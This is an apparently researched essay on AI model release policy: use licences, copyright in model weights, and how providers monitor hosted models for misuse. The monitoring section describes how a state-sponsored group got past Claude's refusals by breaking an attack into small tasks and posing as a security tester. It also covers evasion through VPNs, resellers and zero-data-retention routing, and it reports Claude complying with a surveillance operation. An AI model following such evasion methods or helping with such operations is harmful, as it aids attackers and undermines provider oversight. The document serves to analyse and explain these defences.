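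The obvious objection is that this arrangement gives AI companies a great deal of power. They decide who may use an important technology and for what, profit from selling it, and may answer to nobody for their choices. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also questioned whether publishing weights spreads power. Anyone who downloads a model can use it, but gains no say in how others use it. Some technologies also mostly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are widely available, but the police benefit most from them because they have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, an employee cannot use a worker-surveillance system to monitor their boss.

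These replies show that open release is not the same as democratic control, but they don't remove the objection. Shevlane was describing rules that governments could make, and until they did, a company with a hosted model would alone decide whom to admit, and a rejected applicant would have nowhere to appeal.

Structured access also limits research. Anyone with the weights can examine and test a model without permission. Shevlane thought providers could allow much of this work remotely. A researcher might send the provider a program for examining the model's inner workings, and the provider would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers might get deeper access if they promised not to reveal how to rebuild the model. In 2020, however, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was starting with "a very limited number". *The Compute Divide in Machine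 Learning* (2024) raises the concern that such programmes could entrench inequalities between research institutions.

Researchers who get access still depend on the company they are studying. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned of a perception that auditors could lose early access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets it. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use them. The platform would have helped university laboratories, which often cannot afford to run an API, but someone would still have had to pay for the computers.

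### Forbidden uses in a licence

Shevlane mentioned licences only to note that developers could use them alongside his methods. The RAIL Initiative, a group founded in 2019 to promote "Responsible AI Licenses", made licences its main tool. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued that a developer could share a model widely and still forbid harmful uses, because intellectual property law lets owners attach conditions to what they own. One of their sample clauses covered a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States and barred people from using it anywhere else.

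Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that these licences can be hard to enforce. An owner first has to find out that someone has broken the licence, which is harder with a program running on a private computer than with a photograph on a website. A cloud provider can then cut the user off, but an owner without such technical means "must rely on the threat of legal action". They expected the threat to have some effect, because large organisations have lawyers who check licences before anyone uses the software. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but much less plausible for an anonymous person making fake pictures of a neighbour.

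The first prominent model under such a licence was BLOOM, a large multilingual language model released in July 2022 by BigScience, an open research collaboration. In the preamble to the licence, BigScience (2022) observed that only a few companies and institutions could develop such models. It wanted to share BLOOM while taking "tangible steps" against misuse. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the list of forbidden uses drew on BLOOM's documentation, the participants' views and proposed EU rules on AI. The RAIL Initiative soon started calling licences of this type OpenRAIL. Its *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that "open" means people may use and share the model free of charge and choose their own terms for modified versions, as long as they keep the restrictions on use.

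Stable Diffusion made the approach famous. Stability AI, a London company, first offered this image generator as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version launched, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and the official release followed in August 2022. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a default filter for undesirable images whose settings users could "readily" adjust. The filter therefore did little to stop a user who wanted forbidden images, which left the licence as the remaining restraint.

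### How the terms were meant to travel

Stability AI released the model under *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence adapted from BLOOM's. It grants everyone a free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change and share the model. An attachment lists prohibited uses, including harming minors, harassing people, spreading harmful falsehoods, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

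Suppose a small studio downloads Stable Diffusion, trains it further on comic books and offers the result on a website. The studio may write its own terms, but they must include the original licence's use restrictions as an enforceable provision, and it must give recipients a copy of that licence. Running the website counts as distribution, so the studio must also bind its visitors to the restrictions, even though they never receive the weights. The Affero licence had likewise extended free software obligations to software run over a network, but the studio has to pass on only the restrictions and need not publish its changes. If a rival trains a new model on pictures generated by the studio's model to imitate Stable Diffusion, the licence treats the new model as a derivative too, and the restrictions are supposed to apply to it.

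It was much less clear who would enforce the terms at the end of such a chain. Mitchell (2023) examined the wording as a lawyer in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. The studio must make the restrictions "enforceable", but the licence doesn't specify by whom. If a visitor used the website to harass someone, Mitchell could not tell whether the studio, Stability AI or the victim could sue. The studio must also "require" its users to comply, which could mean writing a sentence in its terms or taking offenders to court. He thought a stronger licence could oblige developers to act against offenders, let victims sue, and make each developer report suspected violations to the one before it in the chain. Such reports would have given the original maker some information about misuse.

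The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to the closely related general version of the licence, states that the model's owner decides whether to enforce the restrictions, and that they deter people even if nobody is actively enforcing them. It also cites a clause that lets the owner restrict a misused model "remotely or otherwise". That can work for a model the owner hosts, but Stability AI had no way to switch off a downloaded copy.

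*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models carried a RAIL licence, compared with 61.5% under ordinary open source terms. Developers had also added, dropped and reworded clauses in the RAIL licences, so a company that combined several models might have to follow several different lists of forbidden uses.

### Possession and legal rights

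OpenAI could enforce its rules for GPT-3 without any right in the weights, because a customer whose account it closed could no longer use the model. This worked only while nobody else had the weights or an equivalent model. Stability AI lost that advantage in 12 days through a leak. Cheaper training can remove it without a leak. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 from scratch for about $20.

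The OpenRAIL licences were designed for weights that anyone could obtain, so they needed a right that courts would enforce against people who had no agreement with the licensor. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* defines the licensor as "the copyright owner" or someone acting with the owner's authority, and makes its restrictions conditions of a copyright licence. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, as Henderson and Lemley later argued was likely, the restrictions may not bind people who receive the file from someone who left out the terms.

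## Whether copyright protects weights, argued since the 2023 Llama leak

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link that lets people download a file from one another's computers, for the smallest and largest versions. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, the proposal's title suggested this would help Meta "save bandwidth."

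Meta responded by claiming copyright. On March 20 its agent sent GitHub a takedown notice against llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asserts that the company owns copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, but does not explain which part of the model is a work of authorship, and such notices don't have to. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) shields a website from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a notice, so most sites remove the material before anyone resolves whether the claim is valid. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

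Someone who thinks a takedown was mistaken can send a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. Meta would therefore have had to sue to keep a contested repository offline. Henderson and Lemley report that people began to contest the notices, and that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread. No judge decided whether Meta owned anything in the weights.

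In July 2023 Meta posted its next model, Llama 2, for public download, although US copyright law had not become any clearer. Meta has continued to claim copyright in the models it releases, and its *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who passes on the model to include a copyright notice in Meta's name. Even an untested claim can persuade people to comply if they are easy to identify. For example, the Heretic project took down its modified versions of Llama after a legal notice from Meta, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

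### Whether anyone is the author

Four days before Meta's notice to GitHub, the US Copyright Office published guidance on pictures and text made with AI. Copyright requires a human author, and the Office compared a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user describes what the picture should show and the machine determines how it will look. Under the guidance, a person is an author only if they had creative control over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements.

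Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but not the individual weights. For example, a team that wants a model to argue from a particular political viewpoint can collect texts with that viewpoint and train the model until its answers reflect it. The team has decided how the model should behave but hasn't chosen the value of any weight. Henderson and Lemley think this control is at least as indirect as that of someone typing a prompt. Researchers can now edit some behaviours more precisely, but training still determines most of what a model does.

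A model maker could reply that photographers don't place each speck of colour either. The Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photograph could have an author because the photographer arranged the pose, costume and light. Developers of a large model also make thousands of choices over many months, far more than a person who types one sentence into an image generator. But unlike a photographer, who can picture the result and arrange the scene to get it, an engineer has no particular weights in mind and could not tell good ones from bad by looking at them. The engineer's choices are about what the model will do, and copyright does not normally protect function.

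The best-known US case on AI authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, was not about weights and does not settle whether copyright protects them. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, the courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Thaler had presented the picture as made without any human contribution, whereas a model maker would argue that its engineers contributed a great deal. The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on authorship, which was not about weights either, leaves room for this argument. A lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* (2025) summarised the report's position as no protection for work with no human involvement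 and possible protection for work with some.

### Function and the comparison with object code

Section 102(b) of the copyright statute, which excludes systems and methods of operation, may also prevent copyright from protecting weights. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) traces the rule to an 1879 case about a book on bookkeeping, in which the Supreme Court held that copyright protected the author's explanation but not the bookkeeping system. A federal appeals court later held that a spreadsheet program's menu commands were an unprotected method of operation. McCabe, a former intellectual property lawyer for technology companies, puts weights in the same category because they make predictions possible and nobody can read them as expression. He thinks Congress deliberately left useful mechanisms open to competitors.

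However, an operating system is also functional, and copyright protects it even as unreadable object code, as the court held in *Apple v. Franklin*. In many of the cases software owners lost, the defendant had copied only an interface and written the rest of its program independently, but someone who downloads a model copies the entire file. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge the comparison but reject it because object code carries the expression of the programmer who wrote the source code, whereas weights do not translate anything a person wrote.

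Whether copyright protects weights depends almost entirely on whether they have an author. If being functional disqualified weights, it would also disqualify object code, which copyright protects. *Apple v. Franklin* also depended partly on whether a rival could write different instructions for the same job, and a rival can train different weights for the same job. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will end with different weights, even if the models behave alike. But those differences come from chance rather than from anyone's choice, so the question of authorship remains. If a court found an author in the engineers' choices, it would have trouble explaining why weights deserve less protection than object code.

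### Training data and the running code

A maker might instead claim copyright in the collection of training data, and through it in the weights. US law has no separate right in databases, and it protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it with automated tools. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking nearly everything on the web counts as a creative selection. Even if it did, the maker would have to show that the model, a file of numbers, was substantially similar to the collection, which is rarely the case.

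They also consider a workaround in which a company writes some text and trains its model to memorise it, so that anyone who copies the model also copies the text. They think companies are unlikely to try this in court, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models store the works used to train them. A company that relied on its own memorised text would be supporting that theory.

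The software that runs the weights is the part of a released model most likely to be protected by copyright, but this does little to protect the weights because someone who copies them can usually run them with other software. Even if a developer designed a format that only its own software could read, others could work out the format and write a replacement. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), when it held that Google's copying of a programming interface was fair use.

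The claim to this software is even weaker if an AI system wrote it. The Copyright Office will register a work that mixes human and AI material, but the applicant has to disclose the AI portions and disclaim them. A company would probably keep a useful copyright if its engineers designed the program, chose among drafts and rewrote large parts, but it might own very little if they accepted whatever a model produced from a short instruction. This makes little difference to the protection of weights, since someone who copied them could replace the software anyway.

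### What a licence can enforce

Open licences usually rely on the threat of an infringement suit. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had used files from free software for controlling model railways in a commercial product, without the credits and notices that the licence required. The Federal Circuit held that these requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so a company that ignored them could be infringing copyright and not just breaching a contract. If copyright does not protect an AI model's weights, their maker has no such permission to grant and cannot rely on the threat of an infringement suit.

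Even with copyright, a maker could not turn every rule into such a condition. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts treat some licence terms as "covenants", promises that the owner can enforce only through contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit required a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A requirement to pass the licence on with the model clearly has that link, but a ban on using the model to harass someone may not, because copyright law does not control harassment. The restrictions in the OpenRAIL licences described earlier mostly concern conduct, so firm copyright in weights might not help enforce their rules on harmful use, though it would help enforce their rules on sharing.

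### Why contract does not fill the gap

US courts will usually enforce terms that a user clearly saw and accepted, and Meta and Stability AI require people to accept terms before downloading from their official pages. But people regularly re-upload the models with the licence changed or missing, and others offer Stable Diffusion through websites that display no terms. Someone who gets a model this way has not agreed to the developer's terms.

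A person who agreed to the contract can argue that copyright law preempts it. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts commonly ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim of copying. Under *ProCD*, which many courts have followed, the agreement itself is almost always enough to avoid preemption.

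In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a breach-of-contract claim over copied song lyrics. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe lyrics. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results after another company had copied them from the site. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and relied on its terms of service instead. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which federal copyright law governs.

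Under the view most courts take, federal copyright law can preempt state-law rights over weights even if copyright doesn't cover them. Congress left facts and methods free for the public to use, and a state-law right to control them would defeat that purpose. The Sixth Circuit has therefore described the "shadow" of preemption as broader than copyright's protection. A 2004 Eleventh Circuit decision supports the opposite conclusion for ideas, but Henderson and Lemley think it conflicts with the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

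*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) goes further. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms forbade. Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, concluded that enforcing the terms would frustrate the aims of copyright law (conflict preemption). X's users had only licensed their posts to X, so X had no right to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have overridden fair use and restricted access to material that copyright leaves free, such as user names. Alsup distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. On his reasoning, a signed agreement to install a model at a bank would be safer from preemption than standard terms on a download page. His decision does not bind other courts.

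Many AI providers forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs, and these bans look especially vulnerable. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same situation as *Genius*, since the provider uses a contract to control the copying of outputs it does not own. Courts also dislike owners who use copyright to suppress competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit ruled against a software company whose licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. An AI company would also have difficulty defending its own training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to learn from its model.

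Responsible-use terms, such as bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code, have a better chance of surviving preemption because they address harm rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign by pasting social media posts into ChatGPT and posting its replies on the same site. The group copies text at every step, but OpenAI would be objecting to the campaign's purpose, which a court could accept as the extra element. Alsup likewise thought that state privacy laws would survive preemption because they protect something different from copyright. Henderson and Lemley still see a risk that courts following him would treat a long list of forbidden uses as a private copyright code. A model maker that won might also recover little, because its losses from somebody else's disinformation are hard to measure.

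Some makers may not want to win a lawsuit enforcing their terms against a user. A company that has trained on text collected in breach of websites' terms benefits when courts refuse to enforce those terms. If it sued a user and won, it would strengthen the websites' claims against it. If it lost, the ruling would reveal that its own terms were weak. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses of AI directly.

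Other federal statutes add little protection. The DMCA restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's refusals does not count. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the main federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who misuses a downloaded model on their own computer is even less likely to violate it.

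Contracts work better for a hosted model because its provider deals directly with every customer. But McCabe thinks vendors have used such contracts to recreate the exclusive control that copyright law deliberately withholds. Business agreements often give the customer the outputs while the vendor keeps whatever the system learned, including any improvement from the customer's use. He argues that courts should look closely at these terms before enforcing them.

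### European and Chinese alternatives

European Union law has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment rather than creativity. For 15 years, it lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, an article on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, makes a case for applying this right to weights. The EU's Court of Justice has defined databases broadly enough to include a printed map, and developers invest a great deal in training.

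The article discusses two weak points in the argument. A database must consist of independent items that are informative on their own, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader. The court has also held that only investment in collecting or presenting existing material counts, not investment in creating it. The article responds that training organises information already present in the data. This seems strained, since training creates the numbers in a weight file. If courts accepted the argument, an EU maker could enforce licence terms against people who never agreed to them and control modified versions of its model. Makers outside the EU would not get the right, so it would help a French company such as Mistral but not an American one.

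Chinese courts have gone further in practice. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, trained a model to turn photos and videos of users into animated characters, partly using artists' hand-drawn pictures. Yiruike then added a similar effect to its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' architecture and internal data largely identical, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Douyin in March 2025 under the general clause of China's unfair competition law, not copyright law.

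The court relied on Douyin's investment, the commercial advantage the model gave it, and Yiruike's breach of accepted business ethics. Douyin therefore did not need to show that a person had authored the weights. China's Supreme People's Court included the dispute in a list of typical cases that September, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). It publishes such lists so that courts apply the law consistently. The ruling gives makers some protection against a competitor that takes their weights. It is much less clear how a maker could use it against someone who downloads a model to commit fraud, since a fraudster is not competing with the maker.

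### Other people's works inside the weights

A model can also memorise somebody else's text or picture during training so thoroughly that it can reproduce the work. If the weights count as a copy of that work, anyone who copies or distributes them may infringe the author's copyright, whether or not the model's developer holds copyright in the weights.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but still claimed that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025. In a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025), the judge found that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy". This finding is weaker evidence about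 memorisation than it appears because, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out, Getty did not argue that the model contained its photographs. It argued that the statute covers an article whose making would have infringed copyright in the UK, even if the article contains no copy.

Tobitt (2025) reported that the judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

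A Munich court reached a different result within days of the London judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that fixing a work in a model's parameters makes a copy of it. The two rulings conflict on whether weights can be copies, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents them as a direct contradiction. However, GEMA's case was about particular lyrics that the models could reproduce, whereas Getty had not claimed that the model in its case contained its photographs.

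The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. It ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany (PPC Land, *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, 2026). The Suno judgment is not final, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending that summer (Reed Smith, *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, 2026).

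The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, issued in November 2026, advised the court that the two questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In the United States, the Copyright Office suggested in a preliminary report of May 2025 that weights could infringe if a model had memorised substantial protected material, so whether weights infringe would depend on the model and the work.

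### Why such rulings favour hosting

Suppose a court finds that a model contains 50 song lyrics. A company that hosts the model has the infringing copies on a limited number of servers it controls. It can move the servers to another country, block the lyrics from appearing in answers, or train a replacement and delete the old weights. A company that posted the weights has distributed the lyrics to everyone who downloaded the file, in every country where it was downloaded, and cannot get those copies back. People who share the file and platforms that store it may also be infringing.

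The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that in the Getty case, UK users received the weights only when they downloaded the model. When they used the web version, the weights stayed on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, Stability AI could presumably keep offering the web version in the UK, while the download would infringe.

Hosting would not protect a company completely, since the Munich court's order against Suno also bars Suno from offering the model in Germany and covers training in the United States. But wherever the location of the weights matters, these rulings give makers a legal reason to host that is unrelated to weak protection for their own work. Copyright in the weights would not remove that reason, because a maker that owned its model could still be liable for the songs inside it.

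### If weights had firm copyright

If Congress had given weights the same copyright protection as object code, Meta's notices to GitHub would have had a secure legal basis, and Meta could have sued the people who contested them. A developer could also stop a competitor from openly selling copies of its model. But copyright in the weights would probably not stop the competitor from training its own model on the developer's model's outputs, because that doesn't involve copying the file.

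The makers of the most capable models would probably keep hosting them. OpenAI's reasons for hosting GPT-3, such as the running cost and the ability to respond to misuse, would still apply. Secrecy also protects weights from a foreign intelligence service better than a lawsuit would. These companies might license older or smaller models more freely, since they would lose less if a customer leaked one.

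Firm copyright in weights would probably increase sales to organisations that want to run a model on their own servers. At present a maker has a contract with the customer but may have little recourse against a stranger who obtains a leaked copy. With firm copyright it could sue the stranger too, so it could risk selling to customers it knew less well. Software companies made a similar change when they went from selling to a few corporate clients to selling to the general public.

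Copyright protection would probably make the largest difference for small models that run on an ordinary computer, such as image generators and transcription tools. A company could sell one for a single payment, as game studios sell games, without worrying that a competitor would legally resell the same file. Private piracy would continue, as it did in 2023, when LLaMA spread by torrent even though GitHub treated Meta's copyright claim as valid.

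Meta, Stability AI and BigScience have all released weights without firm copyright protection, so they evidently did not need it to do so. Copyright would help them enforce requirements to give credit or pass on the licence. It could also make open release less common, because a company that now gives a model away might decide to sell copies instead.

In most of these cases, firm copyright protection would move some use from the provider's servers to machines the provider cannot monitor. Makers could then sue people who distribute versions altered for abuse, at least where those people had broken a rule about copying or sharing. But makers would first have to find these distributors, without any record of what the model had been asked to do.

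## How providers monitor hosted models and what they have caught

A provider that hosts its model has a record of how customers use it, at least for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic have used these records to find spies, extortionists and propagandists among their customers, and both publish reports on some of the cases. Many of these customers had done serious damage before the companies banned them, and at least one came back within days.

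### From sign-up to ban

Providers begin restricting access before anyone sends a request. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Russia, China or Iran. Since April 2025 OpenAI has also required organisations to show government ID to use some of its more capable models through the API. According to its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic asks for identification when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of a user in an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. A determined user can get around much of this by using a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, or by going through resellers, who open accounts under false names.

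Requests then usually pass through classifiers, smaller models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful in a particular way. Providers can also run classifiers on the main model's answers. This helps catch disguised requests, because even if a user presents a question about nerve gas as a scene in a play, a useful answer still has to contain the chemistry. When a text scores high, the provider may block the answer or only flag the conversation for later review. The main model may also refuse, since its maker has trained it to turn down some requests.

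Any check slower than this instant one needs stored text. OpenAI usually keeps API logs for 30 days, so its investigators can look back about a month. As of 2025, Anthropic's consumer privacy terms allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

Investigators search the stored text and account data for other accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an odd phrase in their instructions. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic noticed, for example, that two Chinese security operations used the same commercial VPN server. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with the state institutions of adversary countries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian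 science.

Monitoring eventually requires people to read some conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

The mildest response is a warning. In the published cases, the provider normally bans every account it can link to the user and adjusts its detection systems to recognise the same behaviour in future. It may also pass web addresses and account names to other companies, alert victims, or inform the authorities. Some laws now require reports of the most serious incidents.

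### Why most alarms are false

Malicious users are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a very good classifier. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, so that there are 100 malicious conversations. The classifier flags 99% of them, or 99. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless conversations, and 0.1% of nearly 10 million is about 10,000. The chance that a flagged conversation is malicious is therefore

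99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, reading them all would take about 840 hours a day, the work of 105 people on eight-hour shifts.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a new set of classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even if the rate in the example were halved to 0.05%, a reviewer would have only a 2% chance of finding something malicious.

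A second check would help far more if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 98 true flags and only 10 false ones. In practice the errors overlap, because if one classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's draft, another probably will too. Reviewing whole accounts is more promising. The novelist may trigger one or two flags, while an extortion gang sends thousands of requests over several weeks, which look more suspicious together than individually.

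How many false alarms a provider can accept also depends on how it responds to an alarm. Wrongly blocking 10,000 answers a day is a nuisance that most of the people affected can get around by rephrasing the question, but it would be a scandal to ban that many customers a day by mistake.

### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write comments and articles. None had gained much of an audience through the models. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on over 40 networks.

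In a case from August 2026, OpenAI's investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to a larger operation. The posts promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The accounts behind them very likely originated in Russia, and their operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

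The posts typically drew few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators had used OpenAI's models for comments and logo design, but not to write the articles or the "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The ban ended that use of the models but did not shut down the institute.

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had got further. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and its local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly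 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles that OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

Both groups gave themselves away partly by using ChatGPT for internal paperwork. The Russians mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and the Iranians also drafted internal reports with it. OpenAI could then check the claims in these reports against what had appeared online. Work reports had also helped OpenAI a few months earlier, when other operators asked ChatGPT to polish reports that described their security precautions, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

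A ban probably did not stop either campaign for long. OpenAI observed that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and the operators could return to working by hand or switch to another chatbot. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such groups may already use different models at different stages of their work.

### Break-ins, surveillance and weapons work on Claude

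Anthropic's cases involve more direct harm. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal then demanded ransoms, the largest of which exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. It got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into small technical tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

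The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes nine influence cases. Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations, one through a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and one through a tip from OpenAI. The table gives a selection from the whole report.

| Case | What exposed it | Harm before the ban | What the users had left |
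|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | The radio station and its staff |
| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | No sign of a real audience | Their own talking points, which any chatbot could rewrite |
| Attacks on European political parties and media by one hacktivist | Not stated | Access inside at least 14 organisations; theft of donor, member and student records | Public attack software and other models |
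| Phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service | Not stated | A working system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The whole system, which runs on local models |
| Missile guidance software in northern Yemen | Internal investigation | One rocket test, which apparently failed | An offline simulation toolkit |
| Research on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Classifier blocked a request | Anthropic blocked the flagged requests, but the research went on | New accounts within days, and a rival's model |
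| More than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people | Not stated | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks | Real workers and other companies' models |

Anthropic tends to catch influence operations earlier than hacking. An influence operation has to plan its campaign and write its material before publishing it, and the provider's logs record some of that work. A hack can be over in an afternoon. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a prompt human investigation takes days, so only an automatic block can stop an attack that fast.

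The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much ordinary misuse the company finds or misses. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited systematic data on how common criminal AI use is. The selection may also serve the companies' interests. A ban on a foreign propagandist makes a provider look vigilant, and a large part of Anthropic's September report accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. But Anthropic also reports failures, including a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

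### Zero data retention and cloud resale

Zero data retention still lets a classifier score a request as it arrives and block the answer, but it prevents most later monitoring. Once the server discards the text, an investigator cannot reread last week's conversations or find a pattern spread over 50 requests that each look innocent.

A platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not operate. It sent their requests through servers in the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Anthropic's classifier still blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers had built their software using ordinary accounts without zero data retention, which is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about them. After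 the bans in May 2026, the scientists kept accessing Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Businesses have good reasons to want this arrangement. A hospital may have a legal duty to limit who stores patient records, and a law firm owes its clients confidentiality. But providers have started to withhold the arrangement where they consider the risk greatest. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biological abilities safely, and Amazon's 30-day storage of all traffic to Claude Fable 5, described earlier, is another sign of this change.

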